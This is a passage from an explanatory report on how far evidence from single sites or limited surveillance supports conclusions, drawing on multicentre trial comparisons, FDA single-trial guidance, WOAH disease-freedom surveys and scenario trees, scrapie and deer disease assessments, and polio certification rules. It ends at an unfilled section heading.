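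The lowest well in the valley might be a better place to sample because it receives water from the other villages, but that mixing also dilutes any contaminant, perhaps to below the level the laboratory can detect. The investigator could check by putting a harmless dye into the upper wells and seeing whether a measurable amount reaches the lowest one. This would be a positive control for the link between the wells.

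Records from comparable places can help too. Suppose officers in 20 similar districts once tested a single well first and then all the rest, and whenever the first well was clean, the others were too. This is encouraging, but zero failures in 20 trials is still compatible with the method failing in up to 14 percent of districts.

### How results from one hospital hold up in others

Medicine allows a direct comparison of single-site and multi-site results, because researchers often test the same treatment both in single hospitals and across many. Hospitals that follow the same protocol still differ in their patients, policies and practices (Islam and Bangdiwala, 2024, *Accounting for center-level effects in multicenter randomized controlled trials*). *Accounting for center in the Early External Cephalic Version trials* notes that staff within one hospital tend to manage patients alike, so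 the patients' outcomes may be correlated. Standard statistical tests assume that outcomes are uncorrelated.

Intensive-care doctors were already worried about relying on single-hospital results when *Why we should be wary of single-center trials* (Bellomo, Warrillow and Reade, 2009) discussed prominent ones that later multicentre trials had not matched. The first broad measurement of the problem came in 2011, when *Single-center trials show larger treatment effects than multicenter trials* (Dechartres, Boutron and colleagues) examined 48 meta-analyses, which pool the trials of a treatment. These contained 421 randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes such as death, 223 from a single centre and 198 from several.

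An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome with a treatment divided by the odds without it, so when the outcome is death, a ratio below 1 means the treatment helps. Within each meta-analysis, the single-centre odds ratio was on average 0.73 times the multicentre one (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 0.83). If 20 in every 100 patients die without a treatment and multicentre trials find that 17 die with it, single-centre trials of the same treatment would typically find about 13 deaths.

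Part of this gap comes from trial size. Single-centre trials tend to be smaller, and small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. When Dechartres and her co-authors adjusted for the number of patients, the ratio moved to 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97), which in the example means about 15 deaths instead of 13. Adjusting instead for whether the trials had properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get left the original ratio almost unchanged, at 0.76.

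Later work gives a less consistent picture:

- *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* pooled the 2011 results with a similar analysis from 2012, which covered outcomes measured on a scale, and obtained a ratio of 0.78 (0.68 to 0.91). It reports that the 2012 gap was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for sample size. *The evolution of assessing bias in Cochrane systematic reviews of interventions* describes the gap as significant in both studies even after that adjustment.
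- *Single-center trials tend to provide larger treatment effects than multicenter trials* (2013) looked only at deaths among patients with sepsis or with shock caused by infection or heart failure, and reached the conclusion in its title.
- *Sensitivity subgroup analysis based on single-center vs. multi-center trial status* (2016) repeated the comparison on newer meta-analyses. For yes-or-no outcomes, 241 trials showed no gap, with a ratio of 1.02 (0.83 to 1.24). For outcomes on a scale, 173 trials showed a small one, of 0.13 standard deviations in favour of single-centre trials.

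The 2016 interval excludes the original 0.73 but includes the adjusted 0.85. The replication is therefore evidence against a large gap, but it can't distinguish a modest gap from none. Results from one hospital probably overstate a treatment's benefit slightly on average, but the amount for any particular treatment is unknown.

It is hard to tell from the trials of one treatment whether single-centre trials find larger benefits than multicentre trials. *Early outcome of early-goal directed therapy for patients with sepsis* covers trials of a treatment in which doctors steer a sepsis patient's care towards set targets in the first hours. The risk of death was 0.82 times the risk under comparison care in nine single-centre trials (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.02) and 0.95 times in eight multicentre trials (0.81 to 1.11). The difference is in the expected direction, but both averages are imprecise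 enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Differences between centres would scatter single-centre results in both directions, so they don't explain why those results are too favourable on average. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* describes a hypothetical treatment that has no effect overall but appears to help in some places and harm in others. A trial at one centre where it appears to help would report a benefit, because it includes none of the centres that would cancel it out. By the same reasoning, a trial at one centre where it appears to harm would report harm, and a treatment that really works could look useless. For the published average to lean towards benefit, researchers must be shelving disappointing results, journals must be rejecting them, or someone else must be selecting results in some other way. Selective publication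 may not be the whole explanation, because an adjustment for publication bias by Dechartres and colleagues still left a ratio of 0.83.

Selection is at least as dangerous when the results show no hazard. A company that has tested five sites and found the hazard at one can submit data from the other four, or from just the cleanest. An official who receives data from a single site should therefore ask how many others the company tested.

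### What the FDA accepts from one trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs may be sold in the United States, so it regularly has to judge how much one trial can prove. FDA's draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation* (2023) traces the standard to 1962, when Congress first required proof that drugs work. The agency took this to mean two convincing trials in most cases. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could be enough. The draft describes what can serve as confirmation, and requires companies to submit all relevant data from any source so that they cannot submit only the favourable data.

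A single trial may enrol patients at dozens of hospitals, so evidence from one trial does not necessarily come from one site. In an earlier draft, from 2019, FDA said that when a company relied on one large multicentre trial, no single site should be the main contributor to the effect, either because it had a much bigger effect than the other sites or because it had many more patients.

The FDA's position on relying on one trial became confusing in 2026. In February its commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the new default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*. Both men have since left. In June the agency issued a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*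 (2026), which explains how companies can rely on one trial. It does not make one trial the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). The draft is not binding, and the agency took comments on it until 22 September.

Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024. In practice, one was already the most common number of studies per approval from 2017 onwards.

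The 2026 draft no longer contains the sentence about a dominant site, but the agency has relaxed its expectations about the number of trials much more than about the number of sites. It expects a company with only early-phase confirmatory evidence to run a "highly persuasive" trial, which would typically enrol a broad and representative population across multiple sites and give broadly consistent results across subgroups, including geographic regions in a global trial. The agency may also want a stricter significance level if there was little prior reason to think the drug would work.

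Like clustered samples, two trials can be less independent than they look. A useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, and about a 0.06 percent chance of passing two if their errors are independent. But the 2026 draft warns that two identical trials may share the same biases, and suggests that two trials of different design may be more persuasive.

The confirmatory evidence that FDA accepts plays the same role as a linking assumption. It can come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs already on the market. An understanding of how the drug works can also count, for instance when a disease has a single genetic cause and the drug corrects it. The agency ranks the trial data higher, calling it "strong" confirmation, and discusses evidence about mechanism under the heading of flexibility, for cases such as rare or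 life-threatening diseases. Applied to wells, this ranking would put records from comparable districts ahead of an argument about a shared reservoir.

In January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI models, FDA warned that a model can learn features of particular scanners or clinical sites that have little to do with the patient's condition. If every diseased patient in the data was scanned on the same machine, a model could appear to recognise the disease when it was recognising the machine. More test images from the same hospital would not expose the error, because they would contain the same clue. FDA therefore says that test data should generally come from different sites than the data used to develop the model.

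### From benefit to safety

The trial comparisons and the one-trial policy for drugs are about whether treatments work, so the ratio of 0.73 can't be used to correct an upper bound on a hazard. The underlying difficulties still apply to hazards, because harms can also vary from place to place and the people who report the results can be just as selective.

Showing that something is safe generally takes more data than showing that it works. Both the 2023 and 2026 drafts note that a trial large enough to show that a drug works may have too few patients, or follow them for too short a time, to show that it is safe. For example, a trial with about 200 patients in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that halves deaths from 20 to 10 percent. If the drug also causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the 200 treated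 patients will have it.

Averages are also less useful for judging safety. A drug that helps patients in 29 hospitals and does nothing in the thirtieth still works on average, and a regulator could reasonably approve it. But if 29 wells in a district are clean and the thirtieth is contaminated, it is false to say that the district's water is clean, and the people who drink from the thirtieth well fall ill.

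A known mechanism also supports a claim of safety less strongly than a claim of benefit. Knowing how a drug works gives a doctor a reason to expect the same benefit in another hospital, but the drug may cause harm in some other way nobody has studied. The 2026 draft makes a similar distinction for changes to an approved drug's dose or the way patients take it. If the body handles the new version much like the old one, the company may not need new evidence that it works, but FDA may still ask for more safety data.

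## Surveys designed to show freedom from disease

A survey can miss a cattle disease if inspectors visit only healthy herds, or if they visit an infected herd but happen to test only its healthy animals. Veterinary statisticians have worked on both problems for four decades, and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) has included some of their solutions in two codes, one for land animals and one for aquatic animals.

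### What the codes ask for

For land animals, WOAH's *Animal health surveillance* uses "confidence" to mean surveillance sensitivity, which depends on the prevalence the surveyors assume. "95 percent confidence" therefore means little unless they state that prevalence. A survey with a 95 percent chance of detecting a disease that affects 2 percent of herds has only about a 53 percent chance of detecting one that affects 0.5 percent.

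Countries must take clustering into account when they design and analyse a survey, though WOAH prescribes no formula. Surveyors usually handle it by sampling in two stages, first farms and then animals within each chosen farm.

The historical route to freedom requires 25 years without a case but no survey aimed at the disease. A compartment, which is a group of farms that share one biosecurity system, cannot use this route. A country that is already free can sometimes stop testing for the disease altogether, but only if the disease produces recognisable signs and a risk assessment covering every known route of entry supports the decision. WOAH also wants analysts to give older results less weight, since a disease may have arrived after inspectors took the samples.

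### Four routes to a declaration

WOAH's *Aquatic animal disease surveillance* (2024) sets out four pathways for a country to declare itself free of a disease of aquatic animals. All four require basic biosecurity, meaning measures to keep the disease out and a system for detecting it early.

| Pathway | Main evidence | Default minimum period for a country |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of susceptible species | Surveys and import records show that no species able to catch the disease lives there | Six months of basic biosecurity |
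| Historical freedom | Farmers, vets and others have reported no case | Ten years of basic biosecurity |
| Targeted surveillance | Surveys aimed at the disease found nothing | One year of basic biosecurity, then two years of surveys |
| Returning to freedom | Surveys after an outbreak found nothing | Usually the same survey period as for targeted surveillance |

The ten years come from assuming that the early detection system has a 30 percent chance of detecting the disease each year. Its chance of missing the disease for ten years running is then 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. WOAH describes the outcome as a 95 percent likelihood of freedom, although strictly it is a probability of detection. With a 10 percent chance each year, ten years would give only 65 percent confidence, and reaching 95 percent would take 29 years. WOAH therefore sets a longer period for diseases it thinks farmers are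 less likely to notice.

Historical freedom also requires evidence that someone would have noticed the disease if it were present. Infected animals must show signs during at least one season of the year, and people must be watching them and report what they see. Wild fish rarely meet these conditions, so a country may have to add a survey of its wild stocks.

In the targeted pathway, the year of biosecurity before the first survey gives any existing infection time to spread to the design prevalence, the level the survey can detect. Inspectors then survey at least twice a year, normally three months or more apart and in the seasons when the disease is easiest to find. Together the surveys must give 95 percent confidence of detecting infection in 2 percent of farms and 2 percent of the animals on an infected farm, unless the country can justify higher figures.

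WOAH's table of sample sizes can be used to calculate how many fish such a survey needs. With a perfect test, an inspector must sample 149 fish from a large farm to have a 95 percent chance of detecting infection if 2 percent of the farm's fish are infected. Sampling a farm this way is equivalent to using a single test with 95 percent sensitivity, for which the table gives a sample size of 157 farms. The whole programme therefore requires about 23,400 fish.

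False positives increase the required sample size more than missed infections do. A test that misses 10 percent of infected fish but gives no false positives raises the sample from 149 to 165 fish. A test that detects every infected fish but wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones raises it to 524. With the second test, the population can pass with up to nine positives, provided that officials make every effort to confirm that all of them are false.

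The country makes the declaration itself. WOAH may publish it after an administrative and technical check, but publication does not mean that WOAH endorses the claim.

### The scenario tree

These sample sizes assume that all farms are equally likely to be infected and that all the evidence comes from one kind of survey. But some farms run a higher risk than others, and a country may combine surveys with slaughterhouse inspections and farmers' reports. In 2007, Martin, Cameron and Greiner published the scenario tree method for such cases. The analyst supposes that the disease is present, draws every path by which the system could find it, and adds up the probabilities of those paths. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, call this the current reference method.

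An imaginary country has 10,000 cattle herds, a fifth of them near the border with an infected neighbour. The analyst first chooses two design prevalences, assuming that the disease, if present, infects 1 percent of herds and 10 percent of the animals in an infected herd.

Next she works out the chance of detecting the disease in an infected herd. Inspectors test 20 animals in each herd they visit, and the test detects 90 percent of infected animals. The chance that any one animal in an infected herd is infected and tests positive is therefore 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 percent. The chance that at least one of the 20 tests positive is 1 − 0.91^20, or 84.8 percent.

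She then weights the herds by risk. If a border herd is four times as likely to be infected as an inland one, the average relative risk across the country is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Dividing each relative risk by 1.6 gives border herds a weight of 2.5 and inland herds 0.625, which keeps the national average at 1 percent.

| | Border herds | Inland herds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a herd is infected | 2.5% | 0.625% |
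| Chance of detecting the disease in an infected herd | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Chance that a visited herd tests positive | 2.12% | 0.53% |
| Herds visited | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one positive herd | 88.3% | 41.2% |

The last row comes from the formula 1 − (1 − *x*)^n, where *x* is the chance that a visited herd tests positive and n is the number of herds visited. The survey misses the disease only if every herd visited in both groups tests negative, which has a probability of 0.117 × 0.588, or 6.9 percent. Its sensitivity is therefore 93.1 percent. If the inspectors had picked 200 herds at random from the whole country, the sensitivity would have been 81.8 percent.

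Farmers' reports form a second part of the system. The disease is mild, so a farmer with an infected herd has only a 10 percent chance of noticing it in a given year. A farmer who notices it has a 20 percent chance of calling a vet, the vet has a 20 percent chance of taking samples, and the laboratory has a 90 percent chance of detecting the infection. The product of these probabilities, 0.36 percent, is the chance of detecting any one infected herd through farmers' reports. With 100 infected herds, the chance of detecting at least one is 30.3 percent. The chance that the survey and the reports both miss the disease is 0.069 × 0.697, or 4.8 percent, so the surveillance sensitivity of the whole system is 95.2 percent.

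The analyst can now apply Bayes' theorem. If the country started with an even chance of being free, a year in which the system finds nothing raises the probability of freedom to 95.4 percent. Over the following year, the disease might come back from the neighbour. If she puts the chance of that at 2 percent, she multiplies by 0.98 and the probability falls to 93.5 percent. A second year with no detections raises it to 99.7 percent. If the country then stopped all surveillance, ten years of exposure to the same risk would lower it to about 81 percent.

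This discount for reintroduction is easy to calculate but hard to justify with data, because a country that has kept a disease out has few past introductions from which to estimate the chance of another. Meletis and colleagues reply that the analyst should treat this estimate as a belief, which may have a rational basis, and make that clear when reporting the result. The calculation also assumes that a returning disease spreads to 1 percent of herds before the next survey. If it spreads more slowly, the surveillance system is less likely to detect it in the first year after its return.

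### What the analyst has to assume

The 95.2 percent in the example depends heavily on the choice of 1 percent as the herd-level design prevalence. The same tests and reports would give 99.8 percent at a design prevalence of 2 percent, and 78 percent at 0.5 percent. A government that wants to pass can therefore improve its result by choosing a higher design prevalence instead of testing more animals.

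WOAH limits this freedom by basing the design prevalence on biology. Within a group of aquatic animals, it should be the lowest prevalence expected once the infection is established. WOAH suggests 1 to 5 percent for infections that spread slowly or arrived recently, more than 5 percent for highly contagious and persistent ones, and 2 percent where there is no reliable information. This approach is sensible, but it does not account for an infection that persists below its expected level, perhaps because of control measures.

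Meletis and colleagues describe another approach, which bases the standard on the expected cost of error. Officials weigh the cost of surveillance against the chance of missing the disease multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose that a country has a 5 percent chance of being infected and that an undetected outbreak would cost $100 million. Raising the surveillance sensitivity from 95 to 98 percent cuts the expected loss from $250,000 to $100,000 a year, so the improvement is worth up to $150,000 a year. According to the review, the cost of an undetected outbreak is hard to predict. The approach can help officials decide how much sensitivity is worth paying for, but they still need another way to choose the design prevalence on which that sensitivity depends.

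Another weakness is that the calculation multiplies the probabilities that each part of the system will miss the disease, which assumes that the parts fail independently. In the example, the survey and the farmers' reports rely on the same laboratory test. If there is a 5 percent chance that the disease would arrive as a strain the test can't detect, the sensitivity of the whole system falls from 95.2 to 90.4 percent, and testing more herds can't raise it above 95 percent.

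WOAH asks countries to allow for links between sources of evidence "where possible". Meletis and colleagues suggest two extensions of the scenario tree that could help. Bayesian belief networks make the relationships between variables explicit, but they need specialised software that few people find easy to use. Simulation models can represent more complicated surveillance and the spread of the disease over time. Either method can account for a weakness that the sources share if the analyst has thought of it and can estimate its effect.

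### Where the risk weights come from

The risk weights can save a lot of money. Switzerland has been free of two viral cattle diseases, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis (IBR) and enzootic bovine leucosis, since 1994, and tests a sample of farms every year to show that it still is. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) looked for a cheaper survey that would still have a 99 percent chance of detecting infection if 0.2 percent of herds were infected.

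Fifteen experts were sent a questionnaire asking how much each risk factor raises a farm's chance of infection, then sent it again with the group's median answers so that they could revise their own. For IBR, the experts judged a fourfold increase most likely for four of the five factors, which included buying many cattle and lying close to the border. Only one of the country's 52,176 cattle farms had all five.

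The proposed IBR survey had two parts, a random sample of 1,158 farms and a targeted sample of 83 high-risk ones. Each part had a 90 percent chance of detecting the disease, so together they had a 99 percent chance. A purely random survey would have needed 2,259 farms. The combined survey cut costs by 40 percent for IBR, but by only 8 percent for leucosis, where experts thought the risk factors mattered less.

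This design gives 83 targeted farms as much weight as 1,158 randomly selected ones, based on expert opinion about risk factors. If those factors made no difference, the targeted sample would have about a 15 percent chance of detecting the disease instead of 90, and the whole survey would have a 91.5 percent chance instead of 99. The random sample limits the effect of such an error. Without it, the analysts could have claimed 99 percent sensitivity from as few as 58 farms if there had been enough farms with all five risk factors, but the claim would have depended entirely on the questionnaire.

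### Scrapie in Slovenia and the Czech Republic

European regulators use scenario trees to judge claims about classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats. The disease has a long incubation period, no test works on live animals, and some animals are genetically less susceptible. The European Union therefore stopped recognising countries as scrapie-free and now recognises them as having a "negligible risk". Among other conditions, a country must have gone at least seven years without a reported case. In each of those years, it must have tested enough animals over 18 months old to be 95 percent confident of detecting scrapie if its prevalence exceeded 0.1 percent.

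The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in the food chain, checks whether the testing was sufficient. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* (Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues, 2024) sorts the animals into four groups, by species (sheep or goat) and by whether they were slaughtered for food or had died or been culled. Its risk weights come from more than five million test results across Europe. Animals that had died or been culled were 1.6 times as likely to test positive as those slaughtered for food. From 2016 to 2022, Slovenia tested between about 2,800 and 3,300 animals a year, most of them sheep that had died on farms.

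*Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic* (Di Piazza, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, 2023) used the same method to assess the Czech application, which covered 2015 to 2021. The table shows surveillance sensitivity in each country's worst and best years. The figures are cautious because 95 percent of simulation runs gave a result at least as high.

| Assumed sensitivity of the test | Slovenia, 2016–2022 | Czech Republic, 2015–2021 |
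|---|---|---|
| 99.6% (laboratory result) | 97.3–99.4% | 99.5–99.99% |
| 90% | 95.0–98.5% | 98.9–99.97% |
| 80% | 92.2–96.7% | 97.8–99.9% |
| 70% | 88.5–94.0% | 95.8–99.5% |
| 60% | 83.6–89.7% | 92.5–98.6% |
| 50% | 77.0–83.5% | 87.4–96.4% |

The assumptions about sensitivity vary widely because the tests perform better on laboratory samples than in infected herds. In the laboratory, the least sensitive of the tests considered detected 245 of 246 positive samples. Three studies of infected goat herds estimated sensitivity at 47, 53 and 64 percent. Early in the disease, the abnormal protein that the tests detect is in only a small part of the brainstem, and a sampler who cuts a few millimetres away can miss it. Nobody has comparable field data for sheep, which made up most of the animals tested.

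EFSA's conclusions therefore depended on the test's sensitivity. Slovenia tested enough animals in every year if the test detects at least 90 percent of infected animals, and the Czech Republic did so in all seven years if it detects at least 70 percent. The EU's guideline for applicants recommends assuming the laboratory figure for sensitivity, and on that assumption both countries tested more than enough animals.

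The requirement is stricter than it looks because it treats each year separately. Even if the test detected only half of infected animals, Slovenia's seven years of testing would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing scrapie that was present throughout, provided that misses in different years were independent. They may not be, because staff who cut the wrong part of the brainstem one year will probably do the same the next.

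The Czech result also depends on an inference about animals that were not tested. In 2021, the country tested 2,640 animals that had died or been culled, and none of the roughly 24,000 that went to slaughter. The tree extends the results to slaughtered animals because scrapie, where it exists, is about 1.8 times as common in the tested group. That is a reasonable inference for a disease that kills. But the law requires tests on animals "representative of slaughtered, culled or found dead on farm". Both assessments assumed that the tested animals represented the groups they came from, and checking this was outside EFSA's mandate.

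### Wasting disease and small populations

Chronic wasting disease is a related brain disease of deer. Norway detected Europe's first cases in 2016. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2023), written for EFSA, reviews results from eight countries that tested 155,660 deer between September 2017 and February 2022. Norway, Sweden and Finland found 31 cases between them. The other five found none, but the review concluded that their evidence was insufficient to rule the disease out.

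Poland's surveillance sensitivity for all deer species together was 96 percent at a design prevalence of 1 percent, the highest of the eight countries. When Koutsoumanis and colleagues analysed each species separately, Poland's sensitivity reached 95 percent only for roe deer. All 31 cases elsewhere were in reindeer, moose and red deer, so Poland's strongest evidence was for a species in which nobody had found the disease.

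Small populations also make freedom from disease harder to show. Suppose that a country has only 16 farms that keep red deer, and that the disease, if present, infects one of them. If inspectors sample four farms and have a 40 percent chance of detecting the disease on an infected farm, their overall chance of finding it is 10 percent. Finding nothing would then raise the probability that the country is free of the disease from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

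Sampling more farms would help, but even if inspectors sampled 15 of the 16, they would have less than a 95 percent chance of including the infected one. To reach 95 percent, they would have to sample all 16 and have a 95 percent chance of detecting the disease in whichever one had it. There is no practical test for live deer, so inspectors depend on animals that die or go to slaughter, and a small farm may not supply enough of them in a few years. The review recommends accumulating results over a longer rolling period and prioritizing deer that were sick or found dead.

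The monitoring also showed that a design prevalence can be far from the true prevalence. The planners had based their figures on North American outbreaks, but laboratory work later found at least five variations of the disease in Europe, none of which appeared to be a direct extension of the American one. In the affected areas of Sweden and Finland, only 0.05 percent of apparently healthy hunted moose tested positive. A system with a 96 percent chance of detecting the disease at 1 percent prevalence would have roughly a 15 percent chance at 0.05 percent.

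The results also gave no reason to keep deer killed on roads in the programme's high-risk category, although officials in Finland and Poland had tested them more than any other high-risk group. When the European Commission asked for criteria for considering an area uninfected, the reviewers judged that they could not develop any, and instead proposed criteria for estimating the probability that the disease is present.

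### Fixing the effort or fixing the outcome

Meletis and colleagues distinguish input-based standards, which specify what countries must do, such as how many animals to test, from output-based standards, which set a result to achieve, such as 95 percent confidence of detecting a disease if its prevalence is 0.1 percent. They note that EU rules are often input-based.

The same number of herd visits can give different levels of confidence that a country is free from disease. In the imaginary country with 10,000 herds, 200 visits give a sensitivity of 81.8 percent if inspectors choose herds at random and 98.6 percent if they visit only border herds, assuming the weights are right. According to the Czech scrapie assessment, a country can meet the EU's minimum for routine scrapie testing and fall short of the requirement for negligible risk.

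Output-based standards let countries with different farms and budgets use different methods to reach the same confidence that they are free from a disease. This is particularly useful for diseases that the EU does not regulate, such as bovine viral diarrhoea, where national programmes differ so much that cattle buyers cannot easily compare countries' claims of freedom. However, these standards depend on models and on large amounts of reliable data about animals, tests and risks.

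Where a disease is still circulating, analysts can estimate some of the model's inputs from the infected herds. Meletis and colleagues describe STOC free, a model that uses each herd's test history to estimate how well the tests perform and how often herds become infected. Researchers have used it to estimate the probability of infection in supposedly free herds in four European countries.

In a country where the disease is absent or rare, the survey results add almost no information, so the model returns the analyst's own assumptions. Even a missed outbreak would not show that the assumed sensitivity was too high, because any sensitivity below 100 percent allows occasional misses. Meletis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for methods that would estimate herd-level sensitivity from data on individual animals.

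## Years without a detected case

A region usually has to go a set number of years without a detected case, while its health workers keep looking, before a human disease is certified as eliminated there. A month without a detected case is stronger evidence of elimination when surveillance that month was more sensitive.

If the monthly sensitivity is 7 percent, each month without a detected case multiplies the odds that the disease persists by 0.93. The table gives the number of such months needed for a 95 percent probability that the disease is gone, assuming that the months are independent and that nobody brings the disease back.

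| Monthly sensitivity | Starting probability of freedom 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 101 months | 58 | 15 |
| 7% | 71 | 41 | 11 |
| 9% | 55 | 32 | 8 |
| 12% | 41 | 24 | 6 |

If a region starts with an even chance of being free of the hazard and monthly sensitivity is 8 percent, three years is about the right wait. Three years is too short if surveillance is weaker, while a region with stronger surveillance would spend part of that time paying for control measures it may no longer need. WOAH derived its ten years for aquatic diseases in this way. Polio programmes have also used three years, but that figure was developed less systematically.

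### Two years for smallpox, three for polio

An independent Global Commission will decide whether to certify the eradication of polio. At its first meeting, in February 1995, it took smallpox as a model, according to WHO's *Report of the 1st Meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification* (1995). The smallpox virus had no silent carriers and no animal hosts, so once nobody had the disease, officials could assume that nobody had the virus. They required at least two years without a case, along with records of active searches, rumours and publicity for the reward for reporting a case. Smallpox commission members visited every recently affected country to check those records. They announced the end of smallpox on 26 October 1979, exactly two years after the last known case.

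Poliovirus is harder to rule out because most people who catch it never look ill. Type 1, the only wild type still circulating, paralyses about one in 200 of those it infects. The commission for the Americas, the first region to eliminate the virus, asked for three years without a laboratory-confirmed case. By the time it announced its decision in September 1994, health workers had investigated 6,000 cases of sudden paralysis since the last one linked to wild poliovirus, and laboratories had found no wild virus in 25,000 stool samples. Five months later, the Global Commission adopted the same three-year requirement.

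Nobody had calculated the three-year figure or tested whether it suited all three types of wild poliovirus, which cause paralysis at different rates. The commission later traced the figure to experience with smallpox, plus an allowance for infections without paralysis, and conceded that it had "little scientific basis", according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2022).

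The commission was more exact about surveillance. Polio programmes look for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limpness in a child's limbs that has several causes besides polio. The commission looked for at least one such case a year per 100,000 children under 15. This background rate works as a rough positive control, since a district that reports no paralysis of any kind is probably not looking for it. The commission took a rate above the target as a sign that surveillance was probably working, but thought too little was known about natural variation to treat a lower rate as failure.

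Health workers also had to investigate 80 percent of cases within 48 hours and collect two stool samples from 80 percent within 14 days. Clinics had to send routine reports even when they had seen no paralysis. For the final worldwide certificate, the commission would accept no "blind" spots, such as countries at war.

### A model of silent infection

In 1996 Eichner and Dietz published a model of how long polio could spread unseen. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, in which only some infected people became paralysed. Eichner and Dietz estimated the probability that no silent infections remained as time passed after the last paralytic case. It reached 95 percent after about 2.9 years.

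The commission probably did not base its three-year period on this result, although Nightingale and colleagues write that it used the result to define its initial criteria. The commission had already adopted the period in February 1995, and its own 2022 account describes the modelling as "post hoc". The model may still have helped persuade the commission to keep the period, because it did not finalise its criteria until 1997.

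How long the virus can circulate without paralysing anyone depends on how many people it infects. Suppose it infects 17 people a month in a remote area, or 612 in three years, and paralyses each with a probability of 1 in 200. The chance that it paralyses nobody in that time is 0.995^612, or about 5 percent. Three years without a paralytic case would be even less likely at a higher rate of infection, but a smaller chain of infections could easily go undetected for longer.

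Eichner and Dietz assumed that health workers would report every paralytic case. If they reported only half, the chance of three silent years in the remote area would rise from 5 to 22 percent. For a type of virus that paralysed only one in 2,000 infected people, it would be 74 percent even with perfect reporting. The model also left out sewage testing, which at least 45 countries now use. This testing lowers the chance of missing the virus because it can find it where nobody is paralysed.

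### The current rule for polio

In June 2022 the commission replaced the fixed three-year period with a flexible one of at least two years. It now wants to consider the quality of surveillance in the countries where the virus is endemic, the risk in groups that surveillance barely reaches, and genetic evidence about the last chains of infection. The commission also wants a detailed review every six months, both before and after transmission appears to stop.

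According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* (2022), the commission thought genetic analysis and sewage testing could give confidence in less than three years. Three independent modelling groups had found that a shorter wait could be enough if surveillance was good. Their work covered only Afghanistan and Pakistan, the last two endemic countries, and did not address the risk of missing an imported virus elsewhere.

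The change has not reached everyone. The Initiative's public web page, *Polio Certification*, still gives the requirement as at least three consecutive years.

| Disease | Minimum time without a detected case | Surveillance required |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Two years | Documented, effective surveillance, which commission members checked in recently affected countries |
| Polio, 1995 rule | Three years | Targets for reporting paralysis and testing stools |
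| Polio, 2022 rule | Flexible, at least two years | Case-by-case review of surveillance, unreached groups and genetic evidence |
| African swine fever, where a country cannot claim historical freedom | Normally three years | Active surveillance |

These periods are similar even though the diseases differ greatly in how easily people notice them, which suggests that convention had a large part in setting them. They are also minimums. Nobody had reported wild poliovirus type 3 since November 2012, but the commission did not conclude until 2018 that the world could be ready to certify its eradication, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication (GCC) reviews criteria* (2018).

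For type 1, the waiting period has not started. The commission relaxed its rule after a year with only six wild cases worldwide. Sewage sites in Afghanistan had no detections for about a year until May 2022, and some of Pakistan's worst-affected areas later went almost 13 months without one. In 2024 the two countries reported 99 cases. Neither lull was long enough to satisfy either version of the rule, but together they show that a year without detections can be weak evidence that transmission has stopped.

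In November 2025 the commission judged it highly unlikely that transmission would stop by the end of 2026. Even if it did, certification could not follow before 2029, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2025). That date fits a wait of either two or three years. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that when the committee met in May 2026, the official target was still to interrupt transmission that year.

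In 2022, the commission concluded that all five regional certifications so far had been correct. Five successes are encouraging, but by the upper-bound formula the rule could still fail up to 45 percent of the time. The regional commission certified Africa in August 2020. Wild polio paralysed a child in Malawi in 2021, and further cases followed in Mozambique. Investigators traced the outbreak to a virus imported from Pakistan, so it was a reintroduction and the declaration had not been false.

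Surveillance in Africa keeps finding vaccine-derived polioviruses, which gives the commission another reason for confidence there. These viruses descend from the live, weakened virus in the oral vaccine, which can regain the ability to paralyse if it spreads long enough among poorly vaccinated people. A system that detects them should also detect wild virus, so they serve as positive controls.

They also show how late the system can detect a virus. Between 2022 and November 2025, African laboratories found 204 "orphan" viruses, whose genes differ so much from those of known relatives that they must have spread undetected for some time. Most came from Nigeria and Chad. A positive control shows that surveillance works where the virus was found, but the orphans suggest that in some places it goes undetected for a long time. In 2024, when the number of type 1 vaccine-derived outbreaks in Africa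 was falling, the commission wondered "whether zero really means zero", according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-sixth Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2024).

### Nigeria, 2014 to 2020

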